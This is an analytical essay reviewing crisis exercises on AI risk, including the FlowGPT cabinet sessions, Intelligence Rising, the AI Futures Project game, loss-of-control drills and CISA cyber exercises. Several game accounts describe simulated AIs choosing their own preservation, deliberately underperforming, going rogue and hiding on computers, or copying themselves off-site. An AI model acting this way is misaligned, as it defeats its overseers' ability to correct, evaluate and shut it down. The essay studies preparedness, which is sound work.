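The order may make something like the FlowGPT scenario more likely in Europe. Afek Shamir, lead author of the RAND Europe report, writes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands reacted by calling for AI sovereignty, which roughly means not depending on other countries for AI. A government that responded by funding a national developer would put itself in the position of the FlowGPT cabinet.

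### Relying on the developer's account

Before restricting FlowGPT, a cabinet would want to know how much the model helps a criminal, how easily criminals get around its safeguards, and how many do. The players had no trustworthy way to assess the risks independently. They depended on assessments the developer volunteered, and the developer had a commercial reason to be reassuring.

Even an honest developer might not know the answers; OpenAI reportedly missed days of hacking by its own agent. The Paris Peace Forum observes that each party sees only part of the chain from an AI model to an attack. A developer might see a customer asking for code that probes a mail server, while a hospital sees that someone has locked its files, and neither can easily connect the two. Over the past three years, most efforts have gone into assessing what models can do before release, but the Forum considers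 the lack of evidence on actual misuse the more important gap.

US politicians have already had to rely on a developer in this way. In December 2025 two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the national cyber director about a hacking campaign that September against 30 organisations, some of them government agencies. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed Anthropic's AI to carry out the attacks largely by itself. The senators relied on Anthropic's own report of the campaign, which the company had chosen to publish. A developer might be under pressure to keep quiet if its government had staked its own reputation on the model.

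The June ban raised the same problem more acutely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic found in its own tests that the technique that prompted the ban was not unique to Fable 5, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the ban took very little away from attackers. But this evidence came from the company that wanted the ban lifted, so a government needs its own testers to check whether it is right.

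The players wanted both independent technical capacity and a structured flow of information from developers, and neither can replace the other. Government testers could measure FlowGPT's capabilities and how well its safeguards hold up, but they would need the developer's records to find out how many criminals used it last week.

Players saw public funding and procurement as leverage for getting such information. For example, a grant contract could require the developer to hand over evidence of misuse within 24 hours. The government would have to include this requirement before paying, because a threat to cut off a national champion during a crisis is not very believable. State backing is therefore one of the few ways to get better information, even though it is also a source of the conflict of interest.

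Shamir and colleagues summarise the three sessions together, so their list of priorities doesn't show whether one country's officials felt the lack of expertise more than another's. The three countries do differ in their involvement with AI safety institutes. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists France among the founding members of an international network of these institutes, launched in 2024, and reports that Germany has since set one up. The Netherlands is not listed as a founding member, except as part of the European Union.

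### When the levers stop working

Most of what a government can ask of FlowGPT's developer depends on the developer controlling access to the model. The competitor's open-weight model removes that control:

| Measure | FlowGPT | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Block criminals | The developer closes their accounts | People running their own copy need no account |
| Strengthen safeguards | The developer changes the model for everyone | Users keep the old version or strip the safeguards out |
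| Look for misuse | The developer searches its records | Nobody has central records of private use |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | Existing copies keep working |

The government would keep only a little of the leverage it had in the first turn, though Shamir and colleagues describe the rival as "eliminating" it. The most capable models need expensive computers, which many users rent, so a government could ask cloud companies to turn away suspected criminals. It could also ask websites to stop offering the model for download. Both steps would at least slow some attackers.

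The rival also affects how useful it is to restrict FlowGPT. If the cabinet restricts FlowGPT and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, the restriction hinders criminals for six months at most, while also burdening legitimate users. That delay is useful if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their defences. Once the rival is out, the restriction mainly affects honest users, because the criminals can switch. Ministers in the first turn have to decide without knowing when that will happen.

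The June ban had a similar weakness. The German Marshall Fund says Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and are beyond the reach of American export controls, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The FlowGPT scenario is harsher because the rival is just as capable. But a criminal only needs a model good enough to break into a badly defended company.

The government also has an advantage in this scenario because FlowGPT's developer depends on state support, which gives ministers some influence over it at the start. A Dutch cabinet would have much less influence if criminals misused an American or Chinese company's model, even if the company kept the model on its own servers. In June, European governments couldn't prevent their citizens from losing access to Anthropic's models. Many countries would therefore start with little influence, much as in the scenario's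 second turn.

Defence depends much less on who controls the model. The players' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on critical infrastructure to find its weaknesses. Of these two, only the simulated attacks would be just as useful after the rival's release.

### What the officials wanted prepared

National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide which systems to protect first. The American players had a similar problem when they wanted to switch off vulnerable machines but had no list of them. The European players wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefences to provide the missing assessment. Such a review is probably one of the easier items to arrange, because a government can do much of it without the agreement of a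 foreign partner or an AI company.

Players found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. For example, a message might tell hospitals that use a certain mail server which update to install that night. The preference is sensible, but it comes from people who send such messages, not from the hospital managers who receive them.

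Cooperation with allies was more contentious. Players debated whether to keep intelligence about the threat within small groups of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A government that learns of a weakness can repair its own systems, but it can also use the weakness to attack others. Secrecy protects less as more criminals exploit the weakness, which strengthens the case for sharing.

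International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and players wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly. The EU has such a framework for cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that a June 2026 exercise tested the updated version for the first time. The framework could help member states coordinate their defences, but it would not make a foreign developer take down an open-weight model.

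Some of the information that players wanted may soon be available, because the EU, California and New York now require companies to report AI incidents. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* objects that "reporting is not response". The FlowGPT sessions suggest that a ministry could receive a prompt and accurate report of misuse and still spend the afternoon debating whether it was a crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers both reporting and response for a different kind of emergency. It recommends that developers set up escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

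### An exercise that was also a lesson

RAND Europe and its partners designed the sessions to give senior officials practice in dealing with AI risks. That is a good reason to hold an exercise, but it makes the findings harder to interpret. The organisers included a state-backed developer and an open-weight rival in the scenario, so it is unsurprising that players in all three sessions discussed both.

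The organisers also based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat came from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila. Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the RAND Europe report, was a lead writer of the safety report's November 2025 update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). It makes sense for people who know the subject to design the exercises, but if officials left with the safety report's concerns, that may only mean the exercises taught them those concerns. Officials also asked for independent experts to evaluate AI models, and one of the organisers was an institute that does this work.

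Players also saw the crisis as a chance to secure attention, money and political will for lasting improvements, a theme that is less obviously a product of the scenario. They may be right about how budgets grow, but an earlier exercise suggests that they may have been using the session to support aims they already had. The German Council on Foreign Relations, or DGAP (2021), designed an exercise to help EU diplomats confront a taboo subject and found that the diplomats had been looking for an excuse to raise it. It concluded that the more routinely policymakers use such exercises, the more they use them to reinforce existing aims. Pairing colleagues off against one another, which was meant to bring in new thinking, also reinforced old biases. Similarly, an official who had wanted an AI testing institute for years could leave the FlowGPT session with a better argument for it without having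 changed any opinions.

The organisers could easily separate new opinions from old ones by asking each official for three spending priorities before the briefing, after the session, and again six months later. They could also give other officials only the briefing papers and ask them the same questions, to find out whether playing the crisis taught anything that reading about it did not.

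## Games that include AI companies as players

In the FlowGPT sessions, officials played the cabinet and the AI developer was only part of the scenario. In some other games, players act as AI companies and can hide a discovery, mislead a government or release a model without asking anyone. These games are better suited to exploring what happens inside a company before officials hear about it.

The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which is about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. The designers call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, but it is closer to a wargame because the teams compete. Its main purpose is to teach players about AI risks.

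### How a turn works

Four teams usually play, two as the US and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team can take two policy actions, ranging from a treaty to a naval blockade, and decides how to use its AI research capacity. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. If a team wants to keep a move secret, the facilitator resolves it privately.

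Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The facilitator uses these, along with judgement and dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. Research moves the teams up a technology tree with four levels. The top level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Several teams often do this on the final turn, and each rolls separately. A single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for every team, so the danger grows with the number of teams deploying one. If three teams each had a 70 percent chance of building a safe system, the chance of all three systems being safe would be 34 percent.

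Teams can also sign treaties and break them. In some games the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply, and cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheats.

### No team waited

No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the risks beforehand, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. Meanwhile, they put most of their research into making AI more capable, and either left safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

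Players had less reason to wait on the last turn than a real company would, though, because the game has victory conditions and a team that waits may lose. A real company would still exist the following month and could benefit from a safer product. But if it expected a rival to deploy within days, it might feel much as the players did. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, before anyone reached the top level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe.

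Cooperation between governments also tended to come too late. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the talks usually failed to produce a deal that satisfied both the United States and China. When the two sides did draft a deal in a hurry, one often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The best endings followed years of building trust and a treaty with rigorous verification.

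In some games, government teams were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing mass automation or the most advanced AI. Companies could also keep their research secret, and American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Even when the United States partnered with its AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision on deployment, while the government supplied military protection.

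One of the most common events in the games was a team stealing a company's AI models or the methods behind them. Players often discovered near the end that a rival had copied the work they thought had put them ahead.

### How much of this comes from the rules?

The designers wrote the rules so that companies would move quickly and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. The rules also make it harder for the United States to nationalise a company than for China, by adding checks for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China is therefore partly the designers' own assumption. The refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because players were free to choose otherwise.

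The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, as they acknowledge. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and for most patterns they give a rough frequency such as "often" instead of a count. A fourth author, who had not run any games, led the session in which they compared their recollections. This was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't recover unrecorded details.

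The players were also a narrow group. Only four games were for AI companies, while seven were for university courses and six for student groups. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, and none of the listed locations is in China. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the facilitators report growing acceptance over the years of the idea that China might win the race. But American and European players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, the facilitators found, so these games are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

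One player's surprising choice can still be useful. Georgia Tech describes a simulation that included players representing OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After a health report revealed that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia, the player representing China quickly closed the country's borders and reimposed lockdowns, causing confusion and economic instability around the world. The director, Parv Mahajan, said he could not have predicted it. A planner who wrote out China's response in advance would probably have missed this possibility, though the game isn't evidence that China would actually respond this way.

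### A player for the AI itself

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has run its own exercise more than 30 times. The exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins partway through the group's *AI 2027* scenario, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that is better than any human at writing software. China has stolen the model and is running a copy. Both countries are using the AI to speed up AI research.

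*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which Steven Adler played the AI. Other players took the roles of a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Dice determined its values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity.

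The other players may have to guess the AI's goals. In one run, the American AI was on the humans' side, but it kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified the other American players, who took it for an enemy. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to make the transition to advanced AI go smoothly. Officials in a real crisis could face the same uncertainty, without a player to explain the AI's behavior afterwards.

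Most runs end with someone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. In some runs, governments paid so little attention that they ceded power to the leading company.

Even a government that acts on a clear warning can lose. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, recounts a game in Washington in which the AI went conspicuously rogue and the players took a few months to shut AI down across the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off other AIs that might have helped to fight it. The RAND players who wanted targeted shutdowns worried mainly about the damage from switching off too much. In this game, the shutdown was also too slow and removed a possible defence.

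In their discussion at the end, the Washington players largely agreed that the surviving AI would probably win, but nobody demonstrated that it could. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have planned better. An exercise like this has to rely on people's guesses about what such a system could do, and a group less worried about AI at the start might have guessed differently.

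### Does it matter which government is worried?

One participant played two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, the US government was competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one instead, and the AIs won easily.

The explanation was that the United States had more bargaining power, because it had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could keep developing AI and probably win the race, at some risk that AI would take over. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, when China was the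 one asking for a pause, it had little to offer the American government and a leading company, neither of which cared about the risk.

The comparison is suggestive, but there was only one game of each kind. The AI's goals in the second game came from a random draw that included friendly and hostile ones, so chance may have helped decide the outcome. The exercise's lead developer thought China could have played more aggressively. China had little time to do so, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

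In the second game, there was a power struggle at an American AI company. The AI partly followed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever runs it, so it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote those instructions. A president with every legal power over the company could still need the cooperation of the people operating the AI.

### Turns of years and crises of hours

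These games provide only indirect evidence about decisions that must be made within hours, because their turns cover months or years. A six-hour crisis would last about one three-thousandth of a turn in Intelligence Rising. In the AI Futures exercise, if a 30-minute round covers three months, six hours pass in about five seconds. The games can't show how long it takes to reach a minister or agree on an order.

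These games can help show the situation in which a crisis starts. Suppose an American company discovers at midnight that its newest model has copied itself to outside computers. In a game like Intelligence Rising, the government might not know that the model exists, China might already have stolen it, and the company would have the final say on whether to switch it off. Officials who join at 3 a.m. would have to learn all of this before they could use the remaining three hours. RAND's players, by contrast, begin with an expert's briefing, which skips the period when only the company knows about the problem.

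The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that came closer to this situation. On 8 April 2025, the institute, a think tank, asked participants at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI laboratory. Later updates to the scenario added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. The roles included the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

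Participants had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate and legal. Telephoning the laboratory would be the obvious first step, but it might not confirm the intelligence, because the managers might want to protect the company or, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, might not know what their own system had done. A government that waits for the laboratory's confirmation could therefore lose much of the time it has to respond, while one that acts without it might shut down a laboratory over a false report.

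One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. That doubt is probably justified, but a shorter manual could still name who at each laboratory can confirm an incident, which official takes the call, and who may order a halt while the facts are unclear. The institute concluded that current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. It did not publish what the participants decided or how long they took, so its published evidence for that conclusion is mainly the participants' impressions.

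### What the companies rehearse in private

AI companies could test these first hours far more realistically than any outside group, because they have the models, the computers and the staff who would be on duty. Little is publicly known about whether they do. The planning by executives that Curi describes focuses on the political aftermath of a catastrophe. The planners expect Democrats to move fast to shut down AI, but they also expect obstacles, including a Congress that lacks the necessary expertise, an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

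That kind of planning starts at roughly the point when the short crisis is over. OpenAI's exercises may go further, since they cover "a range of potential scenarios", but a company spokesperson described them as discussions and did not mention anyone timing a real shutdown. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, made the company's Preparedness team responsible for "safety drills" and an advisory group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes a written procedure for detecting, investigating and responding to critical safety incidents, and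 for reporting them to outsiders.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published results from its rehearsals. The most useful figures would be simple, such as how long it took to stop the model after the first alarm and how long it took to inform the government. A company could release these without revealing security weaknesses, but it might prefer not to, because a slow time would embarrass it in front of the members of Congress it hopes to educate.

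## Cyberattack exercises

AI companies have also rehearsed with the US government in two exercises on cyber incidents involving AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, organised both. The first was a four-hour exercise on 13 June 2024. It brought together more than 50 AI experts, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024).

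The scenario was a multi-stage cybersecurity incident in a system that relies on AI. For example, an attacker might corrupt the model a hospital uses to sort patients, then use it to reach the hospital's records. The hospital, the model's developer and the government would each see a different part of the attack. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists what the organisers wanted to learn, including what the parties should tell each other, how companies respond to such an incident, and where their plans fall short.

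CISA used the answers to draft a playbook, a written plan for who does what in a given kind of crisis. A second exercise tested the draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA (2025) released the finished playbook on 14 January 2025. It explains how companies can report AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with the reports.

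The playbook is voluntary, unlike the newer reporting rules in the EU, California and New York. CISA does not appear to have published an after-action report on either exercise, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong or whether the draft playbook helped. In July 2026, the agency said it had "missed" an opportunity to prepare for a security incident and had to write its own playbook while the incident was under way, according to *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026).

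### Cyber Storm

Much more is public about Cyber Storm, a national exercise that CISA holds every two years. For three days, players work from their usual offices, respond to a simulated attack on their own organisation, and contact other participants as they would in a real incident. This format can reveal when calls go unreturned, which a tabletop exercise would not show.

In a March 2022 exercise, simulated attackers planted ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, in office networks and industrial machinery. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) reports more than 2,000 participants and 2,650 scripted injects, the events and messages given to players. In an April 2024 exercise, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes broke into badly configured cloud services, mainly targeting food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes how more than 2,200 people from over 200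 organisations responded.

Some organisations in 2024 had no set process for deciding whom to contact, when, or what to tell them. Others found that their main communication channel was down and had no backup on record. Cloud companies had staff standing by to help but received far fewer questions than expected. This may be partly because some victims could cope alone or had not yet discovered the problem in the cloud. But many organisations bought cloud services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. Most had also never looked closely at the contract that set out how much help the provider owed them.

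Several of these problems had come up two years earlier:

| Question | March 2022 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do we call? | Players recommended short contact guides and backup channels | Some organisations still lacked a contact process or a backup channel |
| What may we share? | Agencies struggled to declassify useful intelligence in time | Agencies spent too long choosing sensitivity labels, and recipients didn't know what they could pass on |
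| Which agency does what? | The national response plan didn't fully divide the work between CISA and the FBI | Companies didn't know what the government would do with their reports |
| Who speaks in public? | Many organisations had a spokesperson and prepared statements | Organisations had trouble judging when to involve press staff |

The first three problems clearly recur. The evidence is weaker for public communication, which largely succeeded in 2022 and was not one of the eight main findings in 2024.

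Organisations may have learned from earlier exercises even when a finding repeats. The 2024 exercise recruited newcomers from the food industry, and a grain company without a contact list in 2024 may never have heard the advice from 2022. CISA also writes of "some" or "many" organisations instead of counting them, so readers can't tell whether the problem became rarer. Tracking the same hundred organisations from one exercise to the next would show whether it did.

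The confusion about federal agencies is harder to blame on newcomers. The national plan was older than CISA, and by the 2022 exercise Congress had ordered CISA to update it every two years. In September 2024 a revised draft had still not been released. The exercises had also raised the question as early as 2010. CISA's history of the series, *Cyber Storm*, describes that year's exercise as a test of roles and responsibilities under a newly written national plan.

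### A scale, and an argument about the scale

The European officials in the FlowGPT sessions had no agreed threshold for calling something a crisis. The US government has a scoring system for cyber incidents, but officials in Cyber Storm IX disagreed about how to score the simulated attack. CISA and its partner agencies rated it "High", or orange. A group convened by the National Security Council replied that an attack of that size should realistically be "Severe", or red.

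The scale still did some good. Everyone agreed that the incident was serious and disagreed only about how serious, and the group recommended setting up the joint body that coordinates agencies in a major cyberattack. But some important agencies lacked the staff to contribute to the score, and time ran out before players could see the body fully at work. In 2022 the same body had formed and held several conference calls a day.

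Even an exercise that runs in real time somewhat misrepresents how long a response takes. Companies normally work on an attack internally before they bring in the government, and the 2022 exercise didn't allow enough time for that. Some senior executives were also busy with real incidents. Their organisations booked time with them in advance or simulated their decisions, which hides how long it takes to reach a chief executive at short notice. In a few cases deputies decided instead, which was probably better practice for a real emergency.

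A simulated attack helps show whether an organisation can stop a real one. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two CISA tests in which a water facility quickly contained the agency's hackers, while a government organisation failed to act on its alerts.

### GridEx and the advice to coordinate

The electricity industry has its own large exercise, GridEx, held every two years by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Utilities adapt a common scenario to their own equipment and practise restoring power after a cyber and physical attack. Executives and government leaders then discuss the wider decisions in a separate tabletop exercise.

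The most recent edition, GridEx VIII, took place in November 2025. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). The American Public Power Association reports that NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026 and plans the next edition for 2027.

The three editions before that all led to calls for better coordination. After the 2019 exercise, NERC urged utilities to review their emergency plans and work more closely with governments, according to Daily Energy Insider. After the 2021 exercise, NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* recommended closer coordination, especially with natural gas suppliers, whose fuel many power stations burn. In 2023 the executives again asked for better coordination between government and industry,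 and for ways to keep voice and data connections working.

The industry may have failed for years to fix its coordination problems, or "improve coordination" may be advice that nobody can finish following. A utility can buy satellite phones and check that they work, but it can't show that it has coordinated enough. A more specific recommendation from 2023 was to look for better ways to send critical data between control centres. A later exercise could at least test whether the data arrived.

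The participants also change between exercises. GridEx had about 7,000 participants in 2019, while NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* gives more than 15,000 for 2023. Many of the 2023 participants were presumably finding the same gaps for the first time.

### Why companies don't pick up the phone

Companies and the government are slow to tell each other what they know, which is the recurring failure that matters most in a crisis lasting hours. Suppose a power company finds an intruder at noon. Its lawyers take three hours to approve a report, the agency that receives it takes two hours to choose a sensitivity label, and the industry's information centre takes another hour to find out whether it may forward the warning. A second power company hears about the intruder at six in the evening, which may be too late if AI agents are carrying out the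 attack.

The company that reports first also gets little in return. It risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while the benefit goes mostly to others who haven't been attacked yet. In Cyber Storm IX, players who reported an incident received no follow-up and said this made them less willing to report again. The lack of follow-up may have been partly due to thin staffing for the exercise, since CISA mentions that the FBI's side of it was short of resources. But players also complained about duplicate reporting in real life. A state whose tax, health and transport departments had all been attacked might have to report separately to the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation.

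Information centres pass warnings between companies in the same industry. Sometimes a member gave a centre sensitive information, the centre passed it to the government, and the government then asked the centre not to share it with its other members. This made it harder for the centre to warn the companies most likely to be attacked next.

Players from across the 2024 exercise, including the intelligence agencies, agreed that officials treated much of the information as sensitive because it seemed important, even though it was already public or had come from companies. Officials could stop doing this without waiting for Congress, though fear of liability and the rules on classified intelligence also limit sharing. Outside the exercise, CISA cites a government audit in which 13 of 21 organisations said that limits on sharing classified or sensitive information were a problem.

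Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a commentary on CISA's AI exercise, argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. It would be more useful to ask what each party lacks and what would make another party supply it. For instance, an AI developer might want to know which of its customers are under attack, and a hospital using its model might want to know whether to switch it off. The developer then has a reason to advise the hospital in exchange for learning about the attack.

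The players mostly proposed modest changes. They wanted a single place to report an incident, a short first form with details to follow, and warnings as soon as facts are known instead of after a full report. They also wanted somebody to acknowledge each report personally, which would take very little effort. They named CISA as the natural agency to receive all the reports. That may be right, but CISA ran the exercise and wrote up the results, which may have influenced this finding.

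### Members of Congress take a turn

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted a tabletop exercise in which members of the House of Representatives weighed how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

In a real attack, the president and the agencies, not these players, would choose the response in the first few hours, using powers that Congress had already given them. Lawmakers can have more influence beforehand, by deciding what companies must report, what protection they get when they do, and who may order a system offline. The exercise was therefore probably more useful for teaching the players about an attack than for practicing a response. It also presented an imagined attack to Congress, the audience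 Lawson worries about.

### An experiment with nuclear command

Cyber Storm IX found that teams with clear roles had an easier time. The clear roles may have helped, but those teams may also have had more staff, better software or a more capable manager. An organiser could test whether clear roles help by choosing half the teams at random and helping them assign roles beforehand. Random selection would tend to spread the well-run organisations across both halves.

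*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) applied this method to a much more dangerous decision. Its wargame is about cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to order a launch. Many scholars had argued that a weakness in these systems would make nuclear war more likely, because a government that fears losing the ability to launch may launch while it still can. Others expected uncertainty to make governments more careful. A third group thought the greater danger was overconfidence in one's own cyberweapons.

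The researchers ran the game 12 times, with 580 players in 115 teams. Most of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power, "Our State", in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes control of the region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions. Each game took about three hours.

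Two handouts differed between teams. One said whether the team had an exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command and stop it from launching. The other said whether the enemy had such an exploit against them. The researchers assigned teams at random to the four combinations:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
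| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had an exploit. Being vulnerable without having an exploit seemed to restrain teams, some of which doubted that their weapons would work. Most players wanted to avoid nuclear war, but one reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

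The pattern of nuclear attacks in the second scenario is unlikely to be due to chance. Only 9 percent of teams attacked, about nine or ten teams, and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, each attacking team would have been about equally likely to have one or not, and the probability of all nine having one would be roughly 1 in 500. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is much weaker evidence. If the four groups were about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

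The exploit seems to have encouraged attacks because it offered a way to disarm the enemy. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left it out.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but the handout told teams that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so it was reasonable for them to expect it to work. The teams that had no exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of them included one in their plans anyway, with no information about whether it would work.

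The game also made it easy to be bold. The researchers left out an opponent to keep the sessions comparable, so no team saw its cyberattack fail and missiles arrive. They deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The results therefore show how a very promising cyberweapon changes people's plans, but they are a poor guide to how often a real government would attack.

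### Giving authority away in advance

Some teams dealt with their vulnerability by giving up control, either through automatic launch or through pre-delegated authority, which lets a named person act in a crisis without asking for further permission. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. The team meant this as a deterrent, but a commander who mistook a software fault for a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

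These teams had the same problem as an AI company whose managers might be unreachable overnight. Pre-delegation saves time in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If an engineer wrongly shuts down a model, the company can usually restart it the next day, though it will have lost some business and perhaps harmed customers who depended on the model. A government can't take back a counterattack, so a shutdown is much better suited to pre-delegation.

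## Health and emergency exercises later tested by real events

Cyber Storm and GridEx show that some problems recur across exercises, but not how much those problems would matter in a real emergency. Three health and police exercises can be compared with real emergencies, because events close to their scenarios soon followed. Exercise Cygnus simulated a flu pandemic in Britain three years before Covid-19, and Crimson Contagion did the same in the United States only months before it. Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack in Manchester a year before a real one. TOPOFF, an older American exercise, was not followed by a similar event, but it ran largely in real time and so shows how slowly officials can decide while a disease is spreading.

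### Plague in Denver

Congress told the Department of Justice to organise the TOPOFF exercise, short for "top officials". The Denver part ran from 20 to 23 May 2000 and involved local, state and federal officials and the staff of three hospitals. In the scenario, described in *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (2000), attackers had secretly released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts centre three days earlier. The simulated release caused more than 2,000 cases of pneumonic plague, many deaths and hundreds of secondary infections.

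Pneumonic plague usually kills unless treatment starts within about a day of the first symptoms, so even an afternoon's delay can lead to deaths. *Plague on Your City* (Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, 2001) describes officials making decisions in crowded conference calls, which caused delays. Such calls fill up easily because a decision about who gets antibiotics concerns the state, the city, the hospitals and several federal agencies, and all of them want to be consulted beforehand. If 60 people join and each speaks for one minute, an hour passes before anyone proposes a decision.

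The exercise may have caused some of the crowding on the calls, since people who had set aside three days to play would want to join them. Part of the delay may also have been decision inertia, in which people keep deliberating without committing when every option looks bad. Still, a tabletop exercise with everyone in one room would probably not have revealed the problem at all.

### Exercise Cygnus

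Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, where police, councils and hospitals plan together for emergencies. They worked from their usual offices as far as possible and communicated by phone and email in real time. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

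The scenario began in the seventh week of a "swan flu" pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

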